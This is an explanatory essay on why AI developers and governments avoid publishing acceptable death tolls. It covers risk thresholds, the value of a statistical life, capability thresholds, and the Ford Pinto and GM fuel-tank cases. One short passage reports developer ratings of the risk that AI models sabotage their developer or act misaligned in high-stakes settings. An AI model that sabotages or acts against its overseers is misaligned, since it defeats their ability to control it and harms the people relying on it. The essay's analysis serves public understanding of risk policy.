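# Why companies and governments avoid stating an acceptable number of deaths from AI

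## What stating an acceptable number of deaths would involve

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers and the companies themselves worry that these systems could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or cause large-scale harm with nobody directing them. No developer can show that the chance of such an outcome is zero. A company that releases a system anyway accepts some chance that people will die as a result and, in a statistical sense explained below, some number of deaths.

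*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) states that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to train or release a model. For example, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Few dispute this, but people disagree about whether anyone should say how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators do set such limits. In the United States, failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must be rarer than one in a billion flight-hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. According to the same paper, no AI developer had explicitly set a similar limit. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)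 scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does about them. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

### Risk and expected deaths

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. They take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also prefer it wherever human life is at stake. Under this definition, neither a death toll nor a probability is a risk by itself.

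Take an invented AI model called Heron. Suppose its developer believes that in the year after release there is a 1-in-100 chance that Heron contributes to an accident that kills five people, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it helps someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000. To get the expected deaths, multiply the probability of each outcome by its deaths and add up the results:

(1/100 × 5) + (1/10,000 × 1,000) = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

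Heron would cause no deaths in about 99 years out of 100. The figure of 0.15 deaths a year is an average, so a hundred models like Heron would together cause roughly 15 deaths a year.

Very different risks can have the same expected number of deaths. A 1-in-10 chance of a single death comes to 0.1 expected deaths, the same as Heron's attack, yet few people would regard the two as equivalent, and regulators mostly don't either. Koessler and colleagues found that limits on fatalities in other industries usually consist of several pairs of probability and death toll, often with one limit for the death of an individual and another for events that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability that authorities accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

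### Four kinds of number

In public arguments about AI and deaths, people tend to confuse four figures with quite different meanings. Heron's developer might state them as follows.

| Kind of number | Question it answers | Invented sentence about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) | How much is it worth paying to avoid one expected death? | "We will add any safeguard to Heron that costs less than $13 million per expected death avoided." |
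| Risk threshold, or risk tolerance | How probable may a harm of a given size be? | "We will not release Heron if the chance that it helps to kill 1,000 or more people exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year." |
| Severity cutoff | How large must a harm be to count as a catastrophe? | "We class an incident involving Heron as catastrophic if it kills more than 100 people." |
| Forecast of deaths | How many deaths does the developer expect? | "We estimate that Heron will lead to 0.15 deaths in its first year." |

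Only the risk threshold forbids anything. By the developer's own estimates, the attack is ten times as likely as the threshold allows, so Heron violates it regardless of how much money Heron makes.

The VSL, by contrast, can help show whether a safeguard is worth its cost, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should release Heron at all. If a safeguard halved both of Heron's probabilities, it would avoid 0.075 expected deaths a year, worth $975,000 at $13 million each. Under a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's costs with its benefits in money, the safeguard would be justified only if it cost less than that per year.

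A severity cutoff sorts events into classes. An accident that kills five people falls below Heron's cutoff, though it accounts for a third of the expected deaths. By setting the cutoff, the developer has not declared that accident acceptable or said what probability of larger events it would accept. Readers can still easily mistake such a figure for permission. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a draft bill from Anthropic contained a cutoff of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and Truthdig ran the headline *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026).

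A developer that publishes a forecast of deaths from its own product and then releases the product has fairly plainly accepted that number of deaths, whereas a transport ministry that predicts next year's road deaths has not approved them. This may be why such a forecast is almost as sensitive to publish as a limit.

### What $13 million buys

The value of a statistical life (VSL) probably sounds the most callous of the four, largely because of its name. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from a particular cause this year, on average one of them will die of it. If each would pay $130 to remove the risk, the group would pay $13 million in total to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $13 million.

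The figure depends on how much people would pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does the same calculation in *Mortality Risk Valuation* with $100 per person, which gives $10 million. The Congressional Research Service uses $50 in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, which gives $5 million. Both are teaching examples. The figures that US agencies estimate and use to judge regulations are about $13 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets $13.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

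The EPA states explicitly that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. Each of the 100,000 people paid for a small reduction in their own risk of death, when nobody knew which of them would otherwise have died. Someone who pays $130 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk also has not agreed to die for $13 million. Most people could not raise $13 million to escape certain death, though they would presumably pay everything they had.

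The EPA blames some of the confusion on the term itself, which it compares to a mugger's demand for "your money or your life". The agency has proposed quoting a value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, instead. In the example above, $13 million per statistical life would become $13 per person per micro-risk. The data and conclusions would stay the same. If people object less to the second wording, part of their objection is to the mention of a life next to a sum of money rather than to the resulting policy.

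### Capability thresholds

Most thresholds that AI developers publish are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, has one for AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This wording includes no probability or death toll. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt any statutory definition, although for novel weapons it gives a rough benchmark of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

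What a model can do is only one of the things that determine how many people die. Go back to Heron's attack, and suppose the developer arrived at 1 in 10,000 as follows. Twenty groups a year try to use Heron for an attack, one in 100 of them gets past the safeguards, and Heron's help gives a group that gets through a 1-in-2,000 chance of success:

20 × 1/100 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000

If only two groups try, the risk drops to 1 in 100,000, which is within the risk threshold in the table. Heron's abilities have not changed. A capability threshold is based on something like the last factor in the multiplication, so its result would be the same in both cases.

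Koessler and colleagues observe that developers have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and have paid less attention to how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict, for instance where attackers have no access to the model or society has good defences. It can also make them inconsistent, because a company may unknowingly accept a different level of risk for biological abilities than for persuasion. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to a concrete scenario of harm.

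An AI model's abilities are easier to test than its risks are to estimate, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using capability thresholds alongside risk thresholds. A company would first decide which harms to limit and how probable each may be. It would then model how the AI's abilities could lead to those harms, and set its capability thresholds where the estimated risk would cross the limit. It would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

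Some developers also rate risk directly, in words. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own AI models "very low but not negligible" and concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Its summary gave no figures for either side of that test. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell from these ratings that the estimated risk rose, but not by how much, or how many expected deaths either rating represents.

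### What a published limit would have to specify

Suppose a developer did decide to publish a risk threshold. A bare probability and a death toll would not be enough, because the meaning of both depends on what the developer counts. Koessler and colleagues go through the choices:

- Period. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but a biological weapon might take several years to develop, and the deaths would then fall outside the count.
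- Place. One US nuclear limit covers people within a mile of the plant and another covers the population within 50 miles. Harm from an AI system could occur anywhere in the world.
- Cause. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the product. For a general-purpose technology this lets in a huge number of remote contributions, so a limit might cover attackers who use the model and leave out, say, harm to workers whom it displaces.
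- Scenarios. US rocket-launch rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast). They now allow 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but someone who saw only the two figures would think the rules had become three times as lax.

The choice of baseline is harder. Cyberattacks happen with or without Heron, so it seems fair to hold its developer responsible only for marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for dangers that already exist, provided the limit is on the absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But it is unclear whether "without it" means a world with no AI models or one that already contains competitors' models. If the baseline includes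 competitors' models, each company can truthfully report that it adds little risk while the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues also point to this danger.

Risk in this sense counts only harm, so benefits don't reduce it. If Heron also helped doctors save 50 lives a year, its expected deaths would still be 0.15, but the 50 lives would be a reason to tolerate a higher limit. A company could use almost any of these choices to lower its published number, and critics could dispute almost any of them.

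### Reasons inferred and reasons given

Observers usually give three explanations for why companies and governments don't state a number. The first is a moral taboo. Many people regard trading a life for money as forbidden in itself, and think worse of anyone who calculates the trade. The second is legal exposure, since a plaintiff's lawyer can show a written figure to a jury. The standard example is the Ford Pinto memo, which weighed deaths by burning against the cost of a part. The third is public backlash. These explanations overlap considerably, and a jury's anger at a memo may come mostly from the moral taboo. All three are also inferences about motive, and much of the evidence for them comes from the car industry, court cases and psychology experiments.

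Developers give a different reason, which is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that aviation regulators can draw on accident data and on failures that engineers understand, while frontier AI has little history, its failures may be unlike any before them, and the interactions between technology and society are hard to model. Anthropic has had trouble even with the easier task of measuring what its models can do. When it revised its framework in February 2026, it wrote that some models had clearly approached its capability thresholds but that it was unsure whether they had passed them (Anthropic, 2026). Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high.

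Unreliable estimates are a real problem. Koessler and colleagues, who work at a research centre and argue in favour of risk thresholds, also treat them as the main obstacle. Poor estimates are a good reason not to publish a forecast, and they make it hard to know whether a given model is under a limit. But they don't prevent a company from setting a limit, which is a decision about what to tolerate. Heron's developer could have chosen 1 in 100,000 before it knew anything about Heron. The best counterargument is probably that a limit nobody can check is worth little and would tempt companies to produce conveniently low estimates.

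The Frontier Model Forum also gives a reason unrelated to measurement, which is that risk thresholds involve difficult value judgments that many parties ought to discuss together. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limits. They add that companies already make these judgments implicitly when they decide what to develop and release.

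## The Ford Pinto memo and the Grimshaw trial

People who argue that writing down such a judgment is dangerous usually cite the Ford Pinto memo. The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford sold in North America from September 1970 until 1980. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it, and some people burned to death in these crashes. As the story is usually told, Ford's managers calculated that compensating the victims would cost less than fitting an $11 part, and a jury then read the calculation and awarded $125 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

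The memo and the award were both real, but the memo concerned a different kind of crash from the one in Grimshaw and was not part of the evidence the jury saw.

### The sum

Two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote the memo, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", in 1973. Its best-known part is a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed federal rule to limit fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprinted the analysis's yearly figures.

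| Item | Number a year | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36,000,000 |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12,060,000 |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1,470,000 |
| Total benefit | | | $49,530,000 |
| Cars modified | 11,000,000 | $11 | $121,000,000 |
| Light trucks modified | 1,500,000 | $11 | $16,500,000 |
| Total cost | | | $137,500,000 |

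The printed totals are $49.5 million in benefits and $137 million in costs. The arithmetic is right except that the cost should be $137.5 million. On these figures, the rule would have cost almost 2.8 times as much as it was worth.

That conclusion depends heavily on the value of a death, which supplies nearly three quarters of the benefit. With everything else held fixed, benefit and cost are equal when a death counts for

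($137,500,000 − $12,060,000 − $1,470,000) / 180 ≈ $689,000

or about three and a half times what Grush and Saunby used. The rule would also have broken even if the modification had cost $3.96 per vehicle instead of $11. US agencies now use about $13 million per death, which is far more than $200,000 even after inflation, and at that value the same sum would come out clearly in favour of the rule.

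### Ford's purpose

The $200,000 figure came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, which calculated it in 1972 as the cost to society of a traffic death. NHTSA was considering stricter standards for fuel systems, and Grush and Saunby wrote their analysis for submission to the agency in support of Ford's objection. NHTSA itself accepted cost-benefit analysis as a way to judge safety standards. So the document was fairly ordinary lobbying, in which a company used the regulator's own figure to argue that a rule was not worth its cost.

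Ford had an interest in a high estimate of the cost and a low estimate of the deaths, which is a reason to distrust both. But the regulator, NHTSA, later had trouble with the same estimates. It tightened its fuel-system standard, which covered other crashes as well as rollovers, and in 1983 it estimated that the standard was preventing 400 deaths a year and adding $8.50 to the cost of owning a car. When it evaluated the standard again in 1990, it found fewer fires but no effect on deaths. If the agency could not settle on a figure with years of accident records, the 180 deaths that Grush and Saunby predicted must have been very uncertain.

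### How it became a memo about the Pinto

In August 1977 the investigative magazine Mother Jones published "Pinto Madness", by the journalist Mark Dowie, along with the memo's calculation. Dowie alleged that Ford had known the Pinto was a firetrap and had kept the design because settling lawsuits was cheaper than changing it. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics study of the case, traces Dowie's material to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had received information from lawyers preparing cases against Ford. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer who became the plaintiffs' main witness, also claimed to have been a major source.

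Dowie explained in one part of the article that Ford had written the document to influence NHTSA, as the sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann pointed out in 1999. The heading Mother Jones printed above the calculation even refers to a "static rollover test". But readers mostly accepted Dowie's other claim, that Ford had based its decision to sell a dangerous car on this internal memo.

The memo doesn't fit that reading. Ford built about 3.2 million Pintos in ten years, whereas the calculation covers 12.5 million vehicles in one year, because it includes every manufacturer's cars and light trucks. The $200,000 is an estimate of society's loss from a death, not of what Ford would pay a family in court. The memo concerns rollovers, while the Pinto became notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. And by 1973 the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, so the memo can't have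 guided the decision about where to put the fuel tank.

Dowie also estimated that Pinto fires had killed between 500 and 900 people. NHTSA's investigators counted 27 deaths between 1970 and the middle of 1977 in rear-end crashes where a Pinto caught fire. NHTSA did not establish how many of the 27 would have survived the impact without a fire, or with a better tank, so its figure is not a count of deaths caused by the design. Later writers have often ignored this distinction. *Road Kill*, Anderson's profile of Grimshaw's lawyer in a legal newspaper, attributes all 27 deaths to a design flaw.

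The article had quick effects. NHTSA had turned down a petition about the Pinto in 1974 for lack of evidence, but it opened an investigation within days of Dowie's press conference in Washington. In May 1978 the agency told Ford that the fuel system was defective, and in June Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars to fit a longer filler pipe, a better seal, and a plastic shield between the tank and the parts that could puncture it. Ford denied that the cars were defective and said it was acting to end public concern.

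### The Grimshaw trial

The most famous Pinto lawsuit began with a crash in May 1972. Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger, when the car stalled in the middle lane. According to the appeal opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), a Ford Galaxie hit the Pinto from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the impact drove the fuel tank forward onto a flange or bolt on the axle housing, which punctured the tank, and that fuel sprayed into the passenger compartment through gaps that had opened in the floor. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body, and at the time of the appeal he still faced ten years of surgery.

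On appeal, Ford challenged the punitive damages but not the amount of compensation it owed. To win punitive damages, Grimshaw had to prove "malice", which California courts understood to include conscious disregard for the safety of others. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that Ford's managers knew of the danger and deliberately left it in place, but not that anyone at Ford wanted to hurt people.

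Much of the evidence that Ford knew about the Pinto's weakness came from its crash tests. Engineers had run Pintos and prototypes into barriers at about 21 miles per hour and found punctured tanks and leaking fuel. Modified cars passed similar tests, some with a rubber bladder inside the tank and one with two extra steel members in the rear. Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that Ford's top management knew about the weakness, knew that repairs were cheap, and went ahead to save money.

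The jury also heard that reinforcing the rear structure would have cost $4.20 per car, a smooth axle housing $2.10, a better bumper $2.60 and eight more inches of crush space $6.40. On the plaintiffs' evidence, these four changes, $15.30 in all, would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie struck it at 34 to 38 miles per hour. An appeal court reviewing a jury's verdict must resolve conflicting evidence in favour of the winning side, so Tamura's account presents the plaintiffs' case at its strongest. Other testimony, for example, disputed whether a bladder was feasible at the time.

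The opinion makes it fairly clear that the jury was not shown the Grush-Saunby report, which the trial court had excluded from evidence. Grimshaw's lawyer had told the jurors that Ford carried out cost-benefit analyses and that there was "plenty of documentation for it". Ford complained on appeal that he was referring to the excluded report. Tamura did not dispute the exclusion. He answered that other documents also showed Ford delaying safety features because of cost, and that the court had allowed Copp to testify that Ford balanced "life and limb" against savings and profits. The jurors therefore knew that such analyses existed. Some may also have come across the report in the press, since Mother Jones published it at about the time the six-month trial began.

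Two of the documents they did see dealt directly with cost. One, exhibit 82, was a February 1971 engineering study that put the cost at about $10 for moving the tank above the axle with a protective shield. The study concerned a larger car, but Copp testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto.

The other, exhibit 125, was a financial review that Ford engineers presented to senior managers in April 1971. The engineers expected that many Ford models might need either a bladder or a "flak suit", a rubber shield for the tank, to meet a future federal standard, at $4 to $8 per car. They recommended fitting these from 1976 instead of 1974, which would save $20.9 million according to the opinion's main text, or $10.9 million according to the passage quoted in its footnote. Tamura thought a jury could reasonably infer from this that Ford's management knew how to make the Pinto safe for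 a few dollars and delayed doing so to increase profits.

Exhibit 125 is weaker evidence about Gray's car than this makes it sound. Ford built that car in October 1971, so it would have had no flak suit even if the company had stuck to the earlier date. The engineers also wrote that further tests might show the extra part to be unnecessary. The document does show that managers discussed protecting fuel tanks and the savings from delay at the same meeting.

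Ford had wanted to introduce accident statistics from Washington State to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to injure or kill people by fire. The trial judge excluded these as well as the memo, the most notorious document against Ford. Tamura agreed that the statistics should be excluded, because the study included few Pinto fires, used unreliable police reports, and mixed early Pintos with later ones that Ford had improved.

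In February 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge considered punitive damages of 44 times the compensation excessive and cut them to $3.5 million, which Grimshaw had to accept to avoid a new trial. Both sides appealed, and in 1981 the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award. Ford was worth $7.7 billion at the time and had earned $983 million in 1976, so $3.5 million was about 0.05% of its net worth and 0.4% of its 1976 profit. Tamura's percentages are roughly ten times too low. Gray's family received compensation but no punitive damages, because California law did not allow them in wrongful death claims.

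Ford did better in a criminal court. In August 1978, three teenage girls died in Indiana when a van struck their 1973 Pinto from behind. A grand jury there charged Ford with reckless homicide, and a trial jury acquitted it in 1980. Epstein, in *Is Pinto Criminal?* (1980), noted that Ford had been able to move the trial about fifty miles because of local prejudice, and argued that the case should never have come to court. The acquittal doesn't show that the Grimshaw jury was wrong, because, as Danley explains, the legal question in Indiana was a narrow one about how Ford had handled the recall. Ford's lawyer also defended the car's design, mainly because he feared that the jurors would judge it anyway.

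### Schwartz's argument and the replies to it

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the most influential reassessment, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He called the case "mythical" because the public believed several untrue things about it, chiefly about the Grush-Saunby document. Schwartz thought people were wrong to believe the document had influenced Ford's decisions, and that they had condemned it as unethical largely because it had been described inaccurately.

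He also denied that the Pinto was a firetrap, relying on figures that Danley reports. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for compact and subcompact cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. The overall death rate in Pintos was 8.7% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. Danley remarks that the Volkswagen Beetle and one of the Datsuns did badly enough to make one wonder why nobody wrote about Volkswagen as they had about the Pinto.

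Schwartz nevertheless accepted that Ford had weighed safety against cost in designing the car. In October 1971, the month Ford built Gray's Pinto, its officials decided not to add any of the improvements their engineers had identified and to wait for NHTSA to clarify its rules. He also accepted that the Pinto did somewhat worse than its rivals in rear-end crashes with fire. Its death rate in those crashes from 1975 to 1980 was 2.74, compared with 2.24 for other compacts. If those are yearly deaths per million cars, which seems likely from their size, the two million or so Pintos built by the end of 1975 would account for about one extra death a year. The comparison is rough, because it includes the Beetle, which had no tank in the rear, and some later Pintos with better protection. Schwartz thought the jury was right to hold Ford liable but found the punitive damages hard to justify.

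Defenders of the verdict can accept everything he wrote about the document and most of his statistics. An average record would clear Ford only if the standard were what other companies did, and Tamura held that industry custom is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. When an interviewer later asked an NHTSA engineer why the agency had singled out the Pinto for failing a test that most small cars would have failed, he made the same point by comparing Ford to a shoplifter whose friends had got away with it. On this view, the important comparison is between the Pinto that Ford sold and the same car with $10 or $15 of extra protection.

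It is also unclear whether other small cars were as unsafe as the Pinto. According to Danley, the Chevrolet Vega passed rear-end tests of its fuel system that the Pinto failed. But in moderate-speed tests of 1973 models, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that both cars' tanks tore open and leaked, the Vega's at 39.8 miles per hour and the Pinto's at 38.5. Both results can be right if the Vega was better protected in slower crashes but no longer at about 40 miles per hour. The Galaxie hit Gray's car more slowly than that, so the slower tests are probably more relevant to her death.

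Schwartz's statistics also have the weakness that Tamura found in the Washington study. Ford strengthened the Pinto's rear structure from 1973, so the death rates for 1975 and 1976 combine improved cars with earlier ones and could make the 1972 model look safer than it was. Clarence Ditlow, director of the Center for Auto Safety, still called the Pinto a "safety lemon" in 2004.

Schwartz seems clearly right about the document and the inflated death toll. His criticism of the verdict is less convincing, though he did not reject the whole verdict. Whether Ford deserved punishment depends mostly on what its managers knew and what the repairs would have cost, and the evidence on both was strong even without the Grush-Saunby report.

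### A record of what the company knew

The legal risk in writing down expected deaths comes mainly from the rule on punitive damages. Under the test that Tamura quoted, a plaintiff has to show that the company "was aware of the probable dangerous consequences" and deliberately failed to avoid them. A memo that predicts deaths and recommends against the repair could be strong evidence of both. Tamura also explained that courts want to punish this kind of decision because a manufacturer that only has to pay compensation may find it more profitable to treat that as a cost of doing business than to fix the product. The public believed Ford had made this calculation.

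Yet Ford would have gained little in this trial by never putting a value on a life. The passage that Tamura quotes from exhibit 125 doesn't mention deaths or put a value on them. It contains only engineering assumptions, the cost of a part and the savings from delay, which any large manufacturer would write down. The jurors could connect those figures to the burned passengers on their own. To avoid creating such records, Ford would have had to stop crash-testing its cars or stop pricing repairs. Either would have made its cars less safe and probably made the company easier to sue.

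A careful cost-benefit analysis might not have helped Ford either. Suppose its managers had done the analysis that people imagine, using NHTSA's value of $200,000 per death. By the middle of 1977 Ford had built about 2.5 million Pintos, and moving each tank above the axle behind a barrier would have cost about $10, or $25 million in total. The 27 deaths in the official count come to $5.4 million. Adding one serious burn injury per death, the proportion that Grush and Saunby assumed, brings the benefit to about $7.2 million. This leaves out everyone who died later, and it assumes that the repair would have prevented all 27 deaths. By the regulator's own method, the repair wasn't worth making, but the jury considered Ford's failure to make repairs of this kind malicious and awarded $125 million in punitive damages.

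Meanwhile the law was moving towards cost-benefit reasoning. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that jurors could judge a design by weighing its dangers against its benefits, including the cost of a safer alternative. The Grimshaw jurors did not receive that test because the trial was almost over. Danley reports that Schwartz, a law professor, thought the ruling encouraged manufacturers to weigh such trade-offs, but that many hesitated because jurors found the practice unconscionable. His inference about their motives is plausible, but neither the verdict nor the appeal opinion contains evidence of what other companies did afterwards.

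The trial also cannot show how the jurors would have reacted to the Grush-Saunby table, or whether they would have been more lenient towards a company that had never thought about the cost. Researchers later put similar questions to mock jurors. The document's harm to Ford came through the press. Ford had written it for an agency that knew where the $200,000 came from and which crashes the rule covered, but most of its eventual readers knew neither.

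## General Motors and the mock-jury experiments

In 1973, the year of the Pinto memo, an engineer at General Motors (GM) made a similar calculation about deaths by fire. Jurors in later lawsuits against GM did hear about his analysis, and one jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University who has spent much of his career estimating the VSL, thinks car companies learned from verdicts like this to stop analysing risk. He also ran experiments to test whether jurors punish companies for such analysis.

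### The Ivey memo

The engineer, Edward Ivey, wanted to know how much it would be worth to GM to prevent fires fed by leaking fuel. Accident studies put deaths in crashes with such fires at 650 to 1,000 a year, and Ivey assumed that at most 500 of these were in GM cars. He valued each death at $200,000 and divided the total among the 41 million GM cars on American roads:

(500 × $200,000) / 41,000,000 ≈ $2.44

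Ivey's result was about $2.40 per car. His figure for newly built cars was $2.20, and he concluded that GM could justify spending roughly that much on each new car to prevent fuel-fed fires in all accidents. By the same logic, a part that prevented half of the fires would be worth $1.10.

He seems to have been uneasy about the exercise. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) quotes his warning that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life". Viscusi objects that the value was much too low. It was close to what courts awarded for a wrongful death, which is mostly the family's lost income. The VSL is roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings.

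### The 1999 verdict

Patricia Anderson was driving her four children and a family friend in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu when a speeding drunk driver hit it from behind. The car caught fire and all six were badly burned. In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, the largest such award in any motor-vehicle case. The trial judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

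The plaintiffs argued that GM could have removed the danger by placing the tank nine inches further from the bumper, at a cost of $8.59 per car. On Ivey's figures this was a poor bargain, since it cost about four times what it was worth. It would have broken even if a death had counted for

$200,000 × (8.59 / 2.20) ≈ $781,000

Viscusi redid the calculation with a VSL of $7 million, a typical estimate at the time of the trial, and got a benefit of $77 per car. That overstates the benefit, because the $7 million is in 2000 dollars and Ivey's figures date from 1973. If the $8.59 cost is also in 1970s money, the benefit falls to about $20 per car, which is still more than twice the cost. If GM had valued lives as regulators later did, its own method would have shown that moving the tank was worth the cost.

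But the jurors who spoke to reporters were not asking GM to use a better number. One, Carl Vangelisti, objected that to GM people were "just like numbers". Another said she had seen no evidence that the car was as safe as GM could have made it. Under that standard, a manufacturer would lose whenever it left out any safety feature, however highly it valued a life.

It is hard to say how much of the $4.8 billion was due to the memo. Viscusi wrote in 2015 that the memo's trade-off played a central role in the case, but in an earlier article, *Corporate risk analysis*, he wrote only that the award arose "in part" from GM's analysis. The jury based the amount on GM's advertising budget and its 1998 profits, neither of which relates to Ivey's memo. Some observers thought the recent tobacco settlements had accustomed jurors to thinking in billions. The jury also had in front of it six people with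 severe burns, four of whom had been children in the back of a family car.

Ivey's analysis had already come up in *Moseley*, a Georgia case about a man who burned to death in a GM pickup truck after a drunk driver hit it from the side. Jurors interviewed after that trial kept repeating that "they knew". The jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, charging GM $20 for every such truck on the road and adding $1 million as an "exclamation point". An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1994. Similarly, Ford's 1971 plan to delay fuel-tank protection, an exhibit in the Grimshaw trial, came up again in a Georgia lawsuit over a death in a Mustang II, where the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. Any company lawyer who followed these cases would have noticed that a written calculation can be used in a trial decades later, even one about a vehicle its author never considered.

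### The ignition switch

In February 2014 GM told NHTSA that the ignition switch in some of its small cars was defective. The switch could slip from "run" to "off" while the car was moving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. Within two months the recall had grown to about 2.2 million vehicles. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch. The administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015 and eventually accepted 124.

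GM had known about the fault for years. In 2005 an engineering manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents per car plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million and did not carry one out. Its staff had classified the fault as a customer "convenience" issue rather than a safety issue. The law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five days of identifying it, and NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum allowed, for failing to do so.

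In a confidential memo attached to its settlement with NHTSA, GM told staff to confine reports and presentations to engineering results, facts and judgments, and to avoid words with "emotional connotations". The forbidden words included "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety", as well as "deathtrap", "powder keg", "you're toast" and "Corvair-like", a reference to an earlier GM car with a bad safety reputation. A second memo, for employees who drove company cars, gave "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of an unhelpful comment.

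The lawsuit example suggests that whoever wrote this advice was thinking about how the documents would read in court. So does the ban on "safety", which has no obvious engineering purpose. Some of the advice may have been meant to make reports more informative, since an engineer who writes that a bracket cracked at a certain load tells colleagues more than one who writes that the car is a deathtrap.

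Viscusi was more struck to find no mention, in the 315-page investigation GM commissioned, of any study that weighed the cost of a safer switch against the lives it would save. He made the comparison himself, using the US Department of Transportation's VSL at the time, $9.1 million. At that value, preventing 13 deaths was worth $118 million, more than the $100 million cost of the recall. He acknowledges that this uses hindsight. Some of the deaths also happened before 2007, so a recall would have come too late to prevent them. With 50 deaths, however, the benefit rises to $455 million, and a recall looks worthwhile even if it would have prevented only a quarter of them.

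### Did the verdicts cause the silence?

Viscusi argues that GM, Ford and Chrysler all did detailed risk analyses in the 1970s and 1980s, but stopped because juries and the press punished them for it. He counts ten punitive awards of $100 million or more against the big American car companies, five of them in cases where the company had done a risk analysis. One of the five was *Jimenez*, in which a six-year-old boy was thrown from a Chrysler minivan when its rear door opened. Chrysler had concluded that a stronger latch was not worth 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling, and the jury awarded $250 million. An appeal court later threw out that award too.

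His two 2015 articles differ in how firmly they attribute GM's lax safety culture to the company's response to these awards. In the longer one, he calls this explanation "a reasonable hypothesis" and acknowledges that the causal link is not known. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (2015), he suggests that the lax culture "is a consequence of" that response.

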